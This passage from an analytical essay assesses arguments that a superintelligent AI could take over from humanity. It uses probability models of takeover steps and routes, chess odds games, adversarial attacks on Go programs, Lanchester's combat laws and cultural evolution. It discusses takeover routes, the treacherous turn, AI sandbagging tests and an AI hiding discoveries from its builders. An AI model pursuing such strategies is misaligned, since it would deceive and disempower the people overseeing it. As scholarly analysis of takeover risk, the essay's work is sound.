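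If a dangerous system would pass only 30% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 3.3%. The developer learns nothing from the tests only if safe and dangerous systems are equally likely to pass. People can investigate how well a given system can hide its intentions, and there is little reason to suspect that Watson is good at it.

Danaher criticizes a claim about an AI's goals, but the same pattern appears in arguments about its power. A critic shows that some route to takeover would fail, and a defender replies that a superintelligence would find another that we can't conceive of. Such a reply isn't wrong in itself. When Kasparov gives up his queen, we are right to think he must have seen something we missed, because he has a record of seeing more than we do and because we would stop thinking it if he lost that game and the next twenty. A superintelligence has no such record,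 and defenders rarely say how many routes would have to fail before they changed their minds.

Homeland Security Newswire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?* (September 2026) is more critical of the appeal to the unimaginable. It calls the idea that only a superintelligence could foresee what a superintelligence would do an "annoying catch-22 paradox", and compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The article ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise, with "We'll Never Know" at the vague end, and claims that this order also runs from least to most probable. Taken literally, "an AI kills everyone somehow" can't be less probable than "an AI kills everyone with a virus", because every case of the second is also a case of the first. The ranking makes sense only if "We'll Never Know" means a method nobody has thought of.

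The dog comparison partly undercuts the writer's argument, since people did invent a weapon that no dog could imagine. But people, unlike dogs, know some of the limits on any power, such as the speed of light and the conservation of energy. We can therefore reason to some extent about methods we can't imagine.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines a six-premise argument by Joe Carlsmith, whose fifth premise says that power-seeking by AI systems will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad mostly attacks the claim that AI systems would seek that much power. Money would help him reach many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He says that so strong a claim needs a "correspondingly strong argument". A chapter of his podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty,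 and Existential Risk* has "regression to the inscrutable" in its title, a phrase that would suit a debate in which each refuted route to victory is replaced by one that nobody can examine.

That demand also seems fair for claims about power. Drawing on work by Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad also warns against expecting strong conclusions about AI systems from very few assumptions. The chess argument works because we already know a great deal about chess and about Kasparov, though it can seem to assume very little.

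### The CIA and the bulletproof vest

Defenders complain that critics ask how a smarter agent would win and then argue about the details of the answer. Scott Alexander imagines a man who doubts that the CIA could kill him and demands to hear one way it could. When someone suggests that an agent might shoot him in the chest, he says he will wear a bulletproof vest and declares himself invincible. The conversation turns to what guns the CIA uses and how good the vests are, and everyone forgets how much stronger the CIA is than one man.

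The man is obviously wrong, but we are sure of this because we already know of ways the CIA could kill him. It has guns, money and trained staff, and we can think of poison, bombs and a shot to the head. The example does show that blocking one route, as the vest does, doesn't defeat the claim when we could list many others. But if the threat came instead from a very clever prisoner in solitary confinement, it would be reasonable to ask for one way he could do it. Alexander seems to accept that the question deserves an answer in the case of AI, since he goes on to sketch three kinds of route.

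### Counting steps and counting routes

Both sides also appeal to probability, but they usually count different things. Critics count the steps in a story. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes Yudkowsky's statement in *Time* magazine that the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen", but argues that most doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions. If a takeover needs eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8^8, or about 17%. So a story can be unlikely even though every step in it looks likely.

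The words "once the earlier ones have succeeded" are important. People often estimate each step separately and multiply, which is correct only if the steps are independent. The steps of a takeover probably wouldn't be, since an AI able enough to manage the first few would be more likely to manage the rest. Suppose it is a toss-up whether the AI is extremely able, with a 99% chance at each step, or only fairly able, with a 61% chance. Seen on its own, each step still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all eight succeed is now

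½ × 0.99^8 + ½ × 0.61^8 ≈ 0.47

or 47% instead of 17%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a story gives the probability of its outcome only if each step is necessary. A friend driving to the airport is very unlikely to take any particular route, but that doesn't make arrival unlikely, because if one road is closed the friend will take another. Much of the detail in a takeover story is like a particular turn on that drive, so it would be a mistake to lower the estimated chance of a takeover because the detail is unlikely.

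Defenders argue from the number of possible routes to victory, as MIRI does when it speaks of a hundred lines of attack. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 23% chance that at least one works. If the routes all work or all fail together, that chance is only 5%. The true figure probably lies in between. For example, suppose every route requires human helpers, the AI has a 10% chance of getting them, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 9.7%.

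So a long list of routes doesn't prove much just by being long. Thorstad makes a similar point about motives. He could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but the number of bad options hardly affects his chance of choosing one.

A realistic estimate would have to count both steps and routes. Suppose there are five routes of eight steps each, with an 80% chance of success at every step. If the routes share no steps and are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 60%, even though each has only a 17% chance. If all five begin with the same four steps and differ only in the last four, the chance falls to about 38%. Adding more routes that begin with those four steps could never raise it above 41%, the chance of getting through the shared steps. So a critic who wants to show that takeover is unlikely should look for a hard step that every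 route shares, such as getting control of a power supply.

Alexander points out that a scheme for controlling AI has to work every time, because the AI has to win only once. A constant 1% risk of failure each year would become a risk of about 63% over a century. But the yearly risk might fall if a failed attempt led people to tighten their safeguards, or it might rise if better AI systems made later attempts harder to stop.

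### Who owes what evidence

Yudkowsky is right that people can argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly win without listing its moves. But a claim this strong needs reasons to think that the AI could win from its probable starting position and that skill would decide the outcome. Even one route to victory that survived close inspection would greatly strengthen the case, whether or not a superintelligence would ever use it.

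Critics who hold the strong form, that no amount of intelligence would be enough, need an equally general argument, and refuting one route doesn't provide it. But if able people spend years looking for routes and each one fails when experts examine it, that is some evidence that good routes are rare, and defenders of B should lower their estimates accordingly.

Critics who say only that the claim is unproven have little to prove themselves. But in explaining Bostrom's view, Danaher notes that even a 5% or 10% chance of an existential catastrophe might deserve serious attention, given what is at stake. A person can easily think the claim is unproven and still give it a higher chance than that.

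One result that would count against B is a shared step that AI systems still couldn't complete even after becoming much more capable. Another would be evidence that greater skill soon stops helping in contests with people. For example, researchers might run realistic exercises in which AI systems try to gain money, access or followers while people try to stop them, and find that each new generation of systems does no better despite scoring far higher on tests of reasoning.

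Defenders could reply that the systems were holding back, since Bostrom expects an unfriendly AI to fail some of its harder tests on purpose. This might be true, but defenders should say before the exercises how likely they think it is and what signs of it they would expect to find. If they raise the possibility only after a disappointing result, they are doing what Danaher complained of.

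## How large a disadvantage can superior skill overcome?

A chess champion can count on beating a novice partly because both start with the same pieces. An AI in conflict with humanity would probably start far behind, so B also depends on how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. We can measure this in chess by rating the players and then removing some of the stronger player's pieces.

Players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is Δ points above an opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

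*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. With a lead of 1,000 points, 10^(−2.5) is about 0.003 and *E* is about 99.7%, so the weaker player can expect about three points from a thousand games. The formula assumes that both sides start with equal forces. We can measure a skill advantage in pieces by removing a piece from the stronger side and finding the rating at which opponents score 50%.

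### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program far stronger than any human. Volunteers run versions of it, called the Leela odds bots, that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an unusually strict test. In November 2025 strong players met at a chess club, with prize money to make them play seriously, and 17 of them played 31 games against Leela without one of its rooks. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at the speed of blitz (chess with a few minutes per player) and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points out of 31. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed like a player rated

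2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2321

which is about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. The organisers estimate that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, at knight odds. The second estimate is shakier, because Leela played only two games at knight odds that day. If both are right and the Elo formula holds for handicap games, a player rated 2800, close to the best in the world, would score about 91% at rook odds and 76% at knight odds. So with hours to think, grandmasters should win against a missing rook, and the very best should win against a missing knight.

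People do much worse in fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played three matches against the bots in 2025. He drew the first, at queen odds with very little time. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, described the second in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). Nakamura meant to play three games at knight odds but kept going in the hope of a second win and lost ten in a row. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura expected rook odds to help him more in the third match, but he lost that too, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

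The newest results are from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela had no queen and the human had no queen's knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize by 20 to 14, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. The table compares these matches with three others. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman described the match against Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, in Restrepo's thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025).

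| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen (human without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s a move | Xiong | 14–20 |
| Queen | 3 min | Ehlvest | 3–1 |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Lenderman | 15–3 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players averaging 2166 | 22–9 |

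Ehlvest, then 63, thought he lost mainly because he moved too fast, and four games are too few to prove much. Still, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that a human needs nearly the strength of an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela has no queen, and that even this handicap is too small for many amateurs. In blitz, then, the very best players begin to win when Leela gives up a queen for a knight, and ordinary grandmasters need something closer to a whole queen. The people who make these estimates also build the bots and may be biased in their favor, but anyone can look up many of the games online.

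The size of the disadvantage that skill can overcome depends heavily on how much time the players have to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That gap of nearly 600 points is about three times the estimated rating difference between playing without a knight and playing without a rook.

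### How Leela wins from behind

Anyone who played perfectly with an extra rook would win, so Leela depends on its opponents' mistakes. It gets them partly by avoiding even trades, because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds must often sacrifice even more material. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another strong program, and some players lost with 92%. People who beat Leela in the queen-for-knight games needed more than 70 moves on average, which gave them many chances to blunder.

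Leela needed special training to play well from behind. The forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the bots ran the ordinary program with adjusted settings for the first year, and that networks trained for particular odds then proved much stronger. Leela's skill from an equal position was evidently not enough to make it the best player from behind. Its trainers could also run as many practice games as they liked, whereas an AI planning a takeover could practise only in simulations, which might be inaccurate.

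The handicaps are also smaller than they sound. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side begins with 39 points besides the king. Without its queen, Leela still has 30, or 77% of its opponent's force. A lone king would lose to a full army even if a perfect player moved it. There is no agreed way to convert an AI's starting resources into pawns, but a program on a rented server, facing eight billion people who own the server and the power stations, seems to be further behind than a player missing a queen.

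### Headroom

Leela can give a rook to a master because chess, unlike noughts and crosses, has a great deal of headroom above human skill.

Poker lies between the two. Suppose an expert gains an average of 5 cents a hand from weaker players, while luck typically swings each hand by $10. After 100 hands the expert has only about a 52% chance of being ahead. After 10,000 hands the chance is about 69%, and after 100,000 it is about 94%. Skill wins in the long run, provided the expert can afford to get there. With an average gain of *m* and a typical swing of *s* per hand, the chance that a player who starts with *W* dollars will eventually go broke is roughly

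e^(−2*mW*/*s*²)

which here is about 37% for someone who sits down with $1,000 and 5% for someone with $3,000. So in a game with a lot of luck, even the better player needs resources. An AI whose makers would shut it down after one failed attempt would be playing with a very small bankroll.

Katja Grace argues in her AI Impacts list of counterarguments that the room to improve on human performance varies from task to task, and that nobody knows how much there is in the tasks that would decide a takeover. She guesses "a lot". Some tasks leave little room because people already do them almost perfectly. She suggests that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so no genius could design one twice as good. Other tasks leave little room because they are too hard for anyone. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would add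 only about ten days of useful forecast.

Grace expects plenty of room for improvement where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators, or where thinking time is the bottleneck. In contests, the better side can still win however good both already are, so extra skill does not lose its value as it does with forks. But if both sides improve, neither gains, as in her example of incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers.

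An agent can also partly work around limits on prediction. People who can't forecast next month's weather can still build roofs to protect themselves from it. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will go after many bounces, so they try to keep it where the flippers can reach it. An intelligent agent might similarly avoid plans that depend on guessing exactly what a crowd or a government will do. That would prevent some failures, but it would also rule out many of the intricate schemes people imagine a superintelligence using.

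### Beating a superhuman player by playing badly

Leela's results show that a stronger player can overcome a handicap. But researchers have also shown that in the board game Go, a player who is weak by any ordinary standard can beat a superhuman one without a handicap.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the KataGo network's output for any position but could not see inside the network. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo detects the danger too late. The adversary still won 72% of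 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, so no single Elo rating can describe it. Its results against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but its results against amateurs would put it below them. The trick also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

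Later defences helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary then never won, but after some retraining it won 92% of the time. Another adversary won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.
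- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat every earlier attacker, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and the same ring attack beat it.

Deeper search made the defended programs harder to beat, and the attacks took more effort to find. But even after a huge number of examples, the programs had not reliably learned to protect a ring of stones, which a novice can learn to do in minutes. Tseng and colleagues conclude that making a system superhuman on average does not make it safe from attacks that take few resources.

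This result is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to control a superhuman AI. Its developers could freeze copies of it and attack them as often as they liked, as the researchers did with KataGo, to look for weaknesses before releasing it. The AI would have no frozen copy of humanity to practise on. Once free, however, it might change its behaviour after the first surprise, which a frozen program can't do. The researchers' adversary also lost a great many games while it learned, and humanity might not get a second attempt.

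### When numbers count twice

Armies offer another way to compare quality with quantity. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, and independently the Russian M. Osipov, wrote down equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of fighters left on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one fighter on each side puts enemies out of action. If everyone can aim at any enemy, then

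d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if *aA*² is greater than *bB*² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law. A side outnumbered 100 to 1 needs fighters 10,000 (100²) times as effective as the enemy's. Numbers are squared because the larger side has more people shooting and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

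If the fighters can meet only in single combat, as swordsmen might in a narrow pass, the larger side gains only the first of these advantages. The outcome then depends on whether *aA* is greater than *bB*, so the outnumbered side needs fighters only 100 times as effective. This rule, called the linear law, also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, since a larger force is then easier to hit.

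Both laws assume that the fighters within each side are identical, keep the same effectiveness throughout, get no reinforcements and fight until one side is gone. The laws fail when soldiers run away, or when a government decides that a war isn't worth continuing. In the First Indochina War the French killed about three enemies for every man they lost, by one estimate, and still withdrew in defeat. The laws also fail for a weapon such as a virus, because its damage depends on how many people it can reach, not on how many people released it.

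Effectiveness in these equations mostly reflects weapons and training, so a factor of 10,000 doesn't mean that the smaller side needs 10,000 times the intelligence. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz concluded that in the Europe of his day even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his. Under the square law, that would take soldiers four times as effective, and good generalship apparently couldn't make up that much when both armies had similar muskets. Better planning might still help a lot if it changed which forces fought each other and when.

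Suppose 100 fighters face 10,000, but catch them in 100 separate groups of 100. Each group they destroy costs them 100² × *b* from their total of *aA*², so to beat all the groups they need

*a* × 100² > 100 × 100² × *b*

or fighters 100 times as effective, where a single battle would have required 10,000 times. The smaller side has gained this entirely by choosing its battles.

### Choosing the game

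In a conflict without fixed rules, an agent can often try to choose the kind of contest as well as its battles. A chess champion challenged by a boxer should suggest chess, and an AI would presumably prefer computer intrusion to infantry combat. But the boxer can refuse, and people would have a say in what kind of conflict they fought. They could also get help from software. Kaufman would not have paid the prize to anyone he suspected of consulting a chess program, but a human with an extra rook and an ordinary chess program would almost certainly beat Leela. AI Impacts argues that we should compare an AI with people who have the best available tools, including other AI systems, and Leela's opponents had none.

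An AI could also wait to act until its disadvantage was small, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, whereas Leela has to start every game a rook down. So the starting position that matters for B is the AI's position when it chooses to act, which may be much better than its position when it is built. Waiting also has risks. Leela's opponents played far better with more time, and people might use the extra years to find the AI's weak points or to replace it with a newer system.

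Recruiting could change the odds most. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece joins the side that captured it, and outnumbered conquerors have often relied on local allies in a similar way. If the 100 fighters persuaded 1,000 of the 10,000 to change sides, 1,100 would face 9,000, and the effectiveness they needed under the square law would fall from 10,000 times the enemy's to about 67 times. Winning over a tenth of their opponents would help them far more than doubling their own fighting skill. Whether an AI could do this depends on how far persuasion can be improved beyond human ability, and on what the AI could offer people who already have employers, families and governments.

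## Is intelligence what made humans, and some humans, powerful?

The first premise of the basic argument is that humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent. Bostrom gives the best-known version in *Superintelligence*. He writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He thinks humans have one advantage the gorillas lacked, since we get to act first by designing the machine.

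Notes from the Circus objects that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness but doesn't identify which human abilities give us power over gorillas. It is also a single case, and the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues for a larger sample. Katja Grace's list for AI Impacts includes a pair that, like chimpanzees and ants, suggests greater intelligence doesn't always bring power: elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, though they have little reason to want to.

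### Old brains and new power

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He thinks an increase in innate intelligence almost certainly played no part in the industrial revolution either. If human brains stayed much the same while human power grew enormously, something else must explain the growth.

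Chapman's dates seem too late. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that humans have spread across the globe in the last 60,000 years and now occupy a wider range than any other land species. People who could settle in Australian deserts could already do things that no chimpanzee could. But Chapman's main point still holds. Grace illustrates it with Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power did come largely from intelligence, but most of it was the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his.

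Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. His preface calls the human advantage in general intelligence "modest" and says that it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last. Suppose that each generation adds 1% to the useful knowledge it inherits. After 100 generations, or some 2,500 years, people have 2.7 times the knowledge they started with, and after 1,000 generations they have about 21,000 times as much. A species that forgets as much as it discovers stays where it began. Most of the growth comes late, even though nobody's brain has changed, so the long delay that Chapman describes is consistent with ability having mattered. But the delay does show that ability gave people little power until they had built up a large stock of knowledge, which took humans a great many lifetimes.

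### Explorers who starved

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard and wrote *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), goes further. "It's not our intelligence," he said in a lecture. His best evidence comes from cases where intelligent people lose access to the right culture.

In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back they ran out of food and died at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha had given them fish, and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Nardoo is indigestible and contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so local people ground it, leached it with water and heated it, and ate it with a mussel shell as a spoon. The explorers had seen people prepare it but did not master the method. They also couldn't hunt well, make traps or find water, which Henrich says any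 local adolescent could do.

Sir John Franklin's British expedition to the Arctic in 1845 also failed, though the handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution* (2015) calls it the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped the ships for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd asks why the British couldn't find enough food in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. A magazine article also called *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016) adds that the Inuit name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat".

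These cases show that general reasoning is a poor substitute for local knowledge when people have months to learn what others worked out over centuries. They are weaker evidence of how poor it is, because researchers picked cases that ended badly and other things also went wrong. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* blames Burke and Wills's troubles on poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune, and 129 sailors in one place need much more food than a family of hunters. *The cultural niche* concludes, more carefully than Henrich's slogan, that humans may well be smarter than other creatures, but none of us is nearly smart enough to learn alone everything needed to survive in any single habitat.

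### How groups keep and lose knowledge

Henrich thinks the size of a connected population largely determines how much knowledge it can hold. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, and over thousands of years its roughly 4,000 people lost, or never developed, bone tools, fishing, cold-weather clothing and boomerangs. Their toolkit had about 24 items, while people across the strait in Victoria had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich considers innate differences an unlikely explanation. He cites a study of ten Pacific island societies in which larger populations had more tools and more complex ones.

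He and Michael Muthukrishna also tested the idea in a laboratory. In one experiment, 100 people with no training had to reproduce a picture in a complicated image-editing program, and each could leave up to two pages of advice for the next "generation". Some learned from one person in the previous generation, and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone with five teachers was more skilled than everyone with one. In the other experiment, the first generation were experts, and the groups with more teachers lost skill more slowly.

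A simple model explains why numbers matter. Suppose that each young person copies the most skilled of *N* adults, that the typical pupil falls short of this expert by an amount *α*, and that pupils' results scatter with a spread *β*, so that a few do better than the expert. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long upper tail, average skill rises over the generations only if

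*N* > e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

When *α* is six times *β*, a group needs about 227 people to make progress, and a smaller group slowly forgets. If a skill is harder to copy, so that *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 616 people. But if pupils copy so well that *α* is only three times *β*, a dozen people are enough. Small improvements in learning can therefore make up for having far fewer people, which is a first hint that minds matter after all.

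### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested which abilities distinguish humans before schooling. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have been ahead by a similar margin on all the tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special gift for learning from one another.

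| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding food by the noise it makes when shaken | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

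Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support the second idea and don't support the first. Henrich uses these results to argue that intelligence doesn't explain why humans succeeded and other apes didn't.

The social gap is striking, but the evidence for a tie on physical tasks is weaker than it looks. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. The fourth, in which each child had a single try with a stick, brought their average down to the chimpanzees' level. Without it, the children would average about 80% on cause and effect and the chimpanzees 63%. Guessing also hides differences. In the noise task, the food was in one of two cups, so a subject who guessed would be right half the time. If everyone who didn't know guessed, the children knew the answer on about 70% of trials and the chimpanzees on only 22%. Herrmann and colleagues allow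 that the distinctive human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the human toddlers had already caught up with apes at or near maturity. Henrich notes that people, unlike apes, get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and twenty-five, though he would credit much of that growth to culture, which gives children number systems, maps and a large vocabulary.

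Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) raised another doubt in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. They gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which did about as well as the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. Either a bigger brain adds less ability than people assume, or these tests are poor at detecting what it adds. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the original researchers designed the tests to tap specifically human skills, and that the tests may therefore underestimate other animals.

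Even Herrmann and colleagues attribute the difference between children and apes to something in the mind. Learning is part of intelligence in the cognitive sense, and a child who copies a solution after one demonstration is learning very well. A thousand chimpanzees with a large library would still not build a civilisation. The paper *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* says that individual intelligence plays a key role in building traditions, through creativity, teaching and choosing whom to imitate. It adds that a whole population applying rather weak intelligence over generations can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

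In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple software learners build virtual artefacts on a computer. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time.

Social life and culture may also have shaped human intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes that hunter-gatherers first came to live in fluid, cooperative networks of camps, and that the mental skills behind culture evolved as adaptations to that life. Henrich likewise thinks that growing culture favoured bigger brains, which allowed more culture. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of our dominance is due to intelligence and how much to culture, because each helped produce the other. The first premise is true in the sense that humans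 could not have come to dominate without their minds, but it is false if it means that a human mind, or a somewhat better one, is enough for dominance.

### Would AI systems have the collective advantage?

Anyone who uses the gorilla comparison to support B has to explain where an AI would get what humans got from each other. Much of it may already be available. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which could put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. She is less sure that everything important is written down. People also learn by copying habits, and a factory embodies knowledge that even its owner may be unable to state.

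AI systems can also copy themselves and pass on what they learn. In the model above, exact copying makes *α* zero, so a single teacher can preserve a skill forever. This removes the problem that Henrich thinks the Tasmanians faced. It doesn't guarantee progress, because new skill in the model comes from the scatter among pupils, and identical copies might all miss the same idea. Derex and Boyd found that groups innovated most when they were large and only partially connected, which lets different people pursue different ideas. A developer could imitate this by giving copies different tasks and training.

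AI systems may also have an advantage in numbers. The philosopher Adam Bales expects them to become more numerous as well as more capable. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he suggests that they might outnumber people if companies build them into phones, computers, televisions and cars. But a billion separate assistants with different owners, like a billion strangers, would not necessarily be able to act together.

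The cultural account does weaken one common version of B, in which a single AI somewhat more intelligent than any person soon has better technology than everyone else. Grace thinks this confuses a person with a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician. She therefore doesn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons than a hundred thousand people. She allows an exception for work that depends on the few best minds. If the hardest mathematics problem any person can solve is at level 9, the first machine to solve one at level 10 surpasses both the best human and humanity as a whole. A takeover by a lone machine would be more plausible if it depended on problems of that kind than if it required large amounts of varied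 work.

Gorillas also never shared in human culture, so they can't learn from human writing or buy human weapons. People can use what an AI discovers if it tells them, and Grace expects AI systems only moderately better than humans to add mostly to knowledge that everyone shares. Humans never had to keep their discoveries secret from gorillas, but an AI that meant to gain an advantage over people would have to keep its best ones secret while working for people who built it to share them. That may be possible.

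### Does intelligence make some people powerful?

If intelligence brings power, we might also expect to see this among people who already share a culture. One reason to doubt it is Patel's claim that the most powerful people hold their positions through trust and authority. Grace adds that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, apparently earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also says that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She notes that many people who become famous through cleverness are writers or comedians, who display it, while engineers and scientists, who use it to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous.

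Even a weak correlation between intelligence and influence can make a very intelligent person much more likely to be among the most influential people. Suppose the correlation were 0.3. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, could then expect to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in influence, ahead of about 73% of people. But if both traits follow a bell curve, this person would have about a 3.5% chance of being among the most influential 1%, compared with 0.7% for a person of average intelligence. High intelligence would make that level of influence about five times as likely, though the great majority of very intelligent people would still not reach it.

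Extending this trend to a far more intelligent agent gives a worthless forecast, because no one has observed what happens outside the human range. At the same rate, an agent 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be 6 standard deviations above average in influence. About one person in a billion is that far out, so the agent would rank with the eight or so most influential people alive, which would be alarming but some way short of conquest. But an ability that makes no difference within the human range can be decisive beyond it. A person who can jump 80 centimetres is no more able to escape over a three-metre wall than one who can jump 50, but an animal that could jump four metres would get out every time. An ability that helps in one setting can also be useless in another, however great it is. Sharper eyes help a driver in daylight, but no eyes are good enough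 to see in total darkness. The human data don't show whether enough intelligence would overcome the obstacles to taking power, or whether no amount would.

Grace challenges the assumption that the range of human ability is narrow. In chess, she estimates, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 points separate amateur play from random moves. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and champion level only in 1997. If people differ this much in general ability and the cleverest still don't rule, that is evidence against B. But much of the spread in chess comes from years of practice, so it doesn't show that people differ as much in intelligence. The human range is also a poor guide to how far an AI might surpass the best human, and in chess Leela is far better than any human player.

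A stronger correlation among people would not do much to support the premise either. Clever people may do well partly because they come from richer families or stay longer in education. They also compete in examinations and job interviews, which reward ability, and they have legal rights, a body and a vote. An AI might have none of these advantages.

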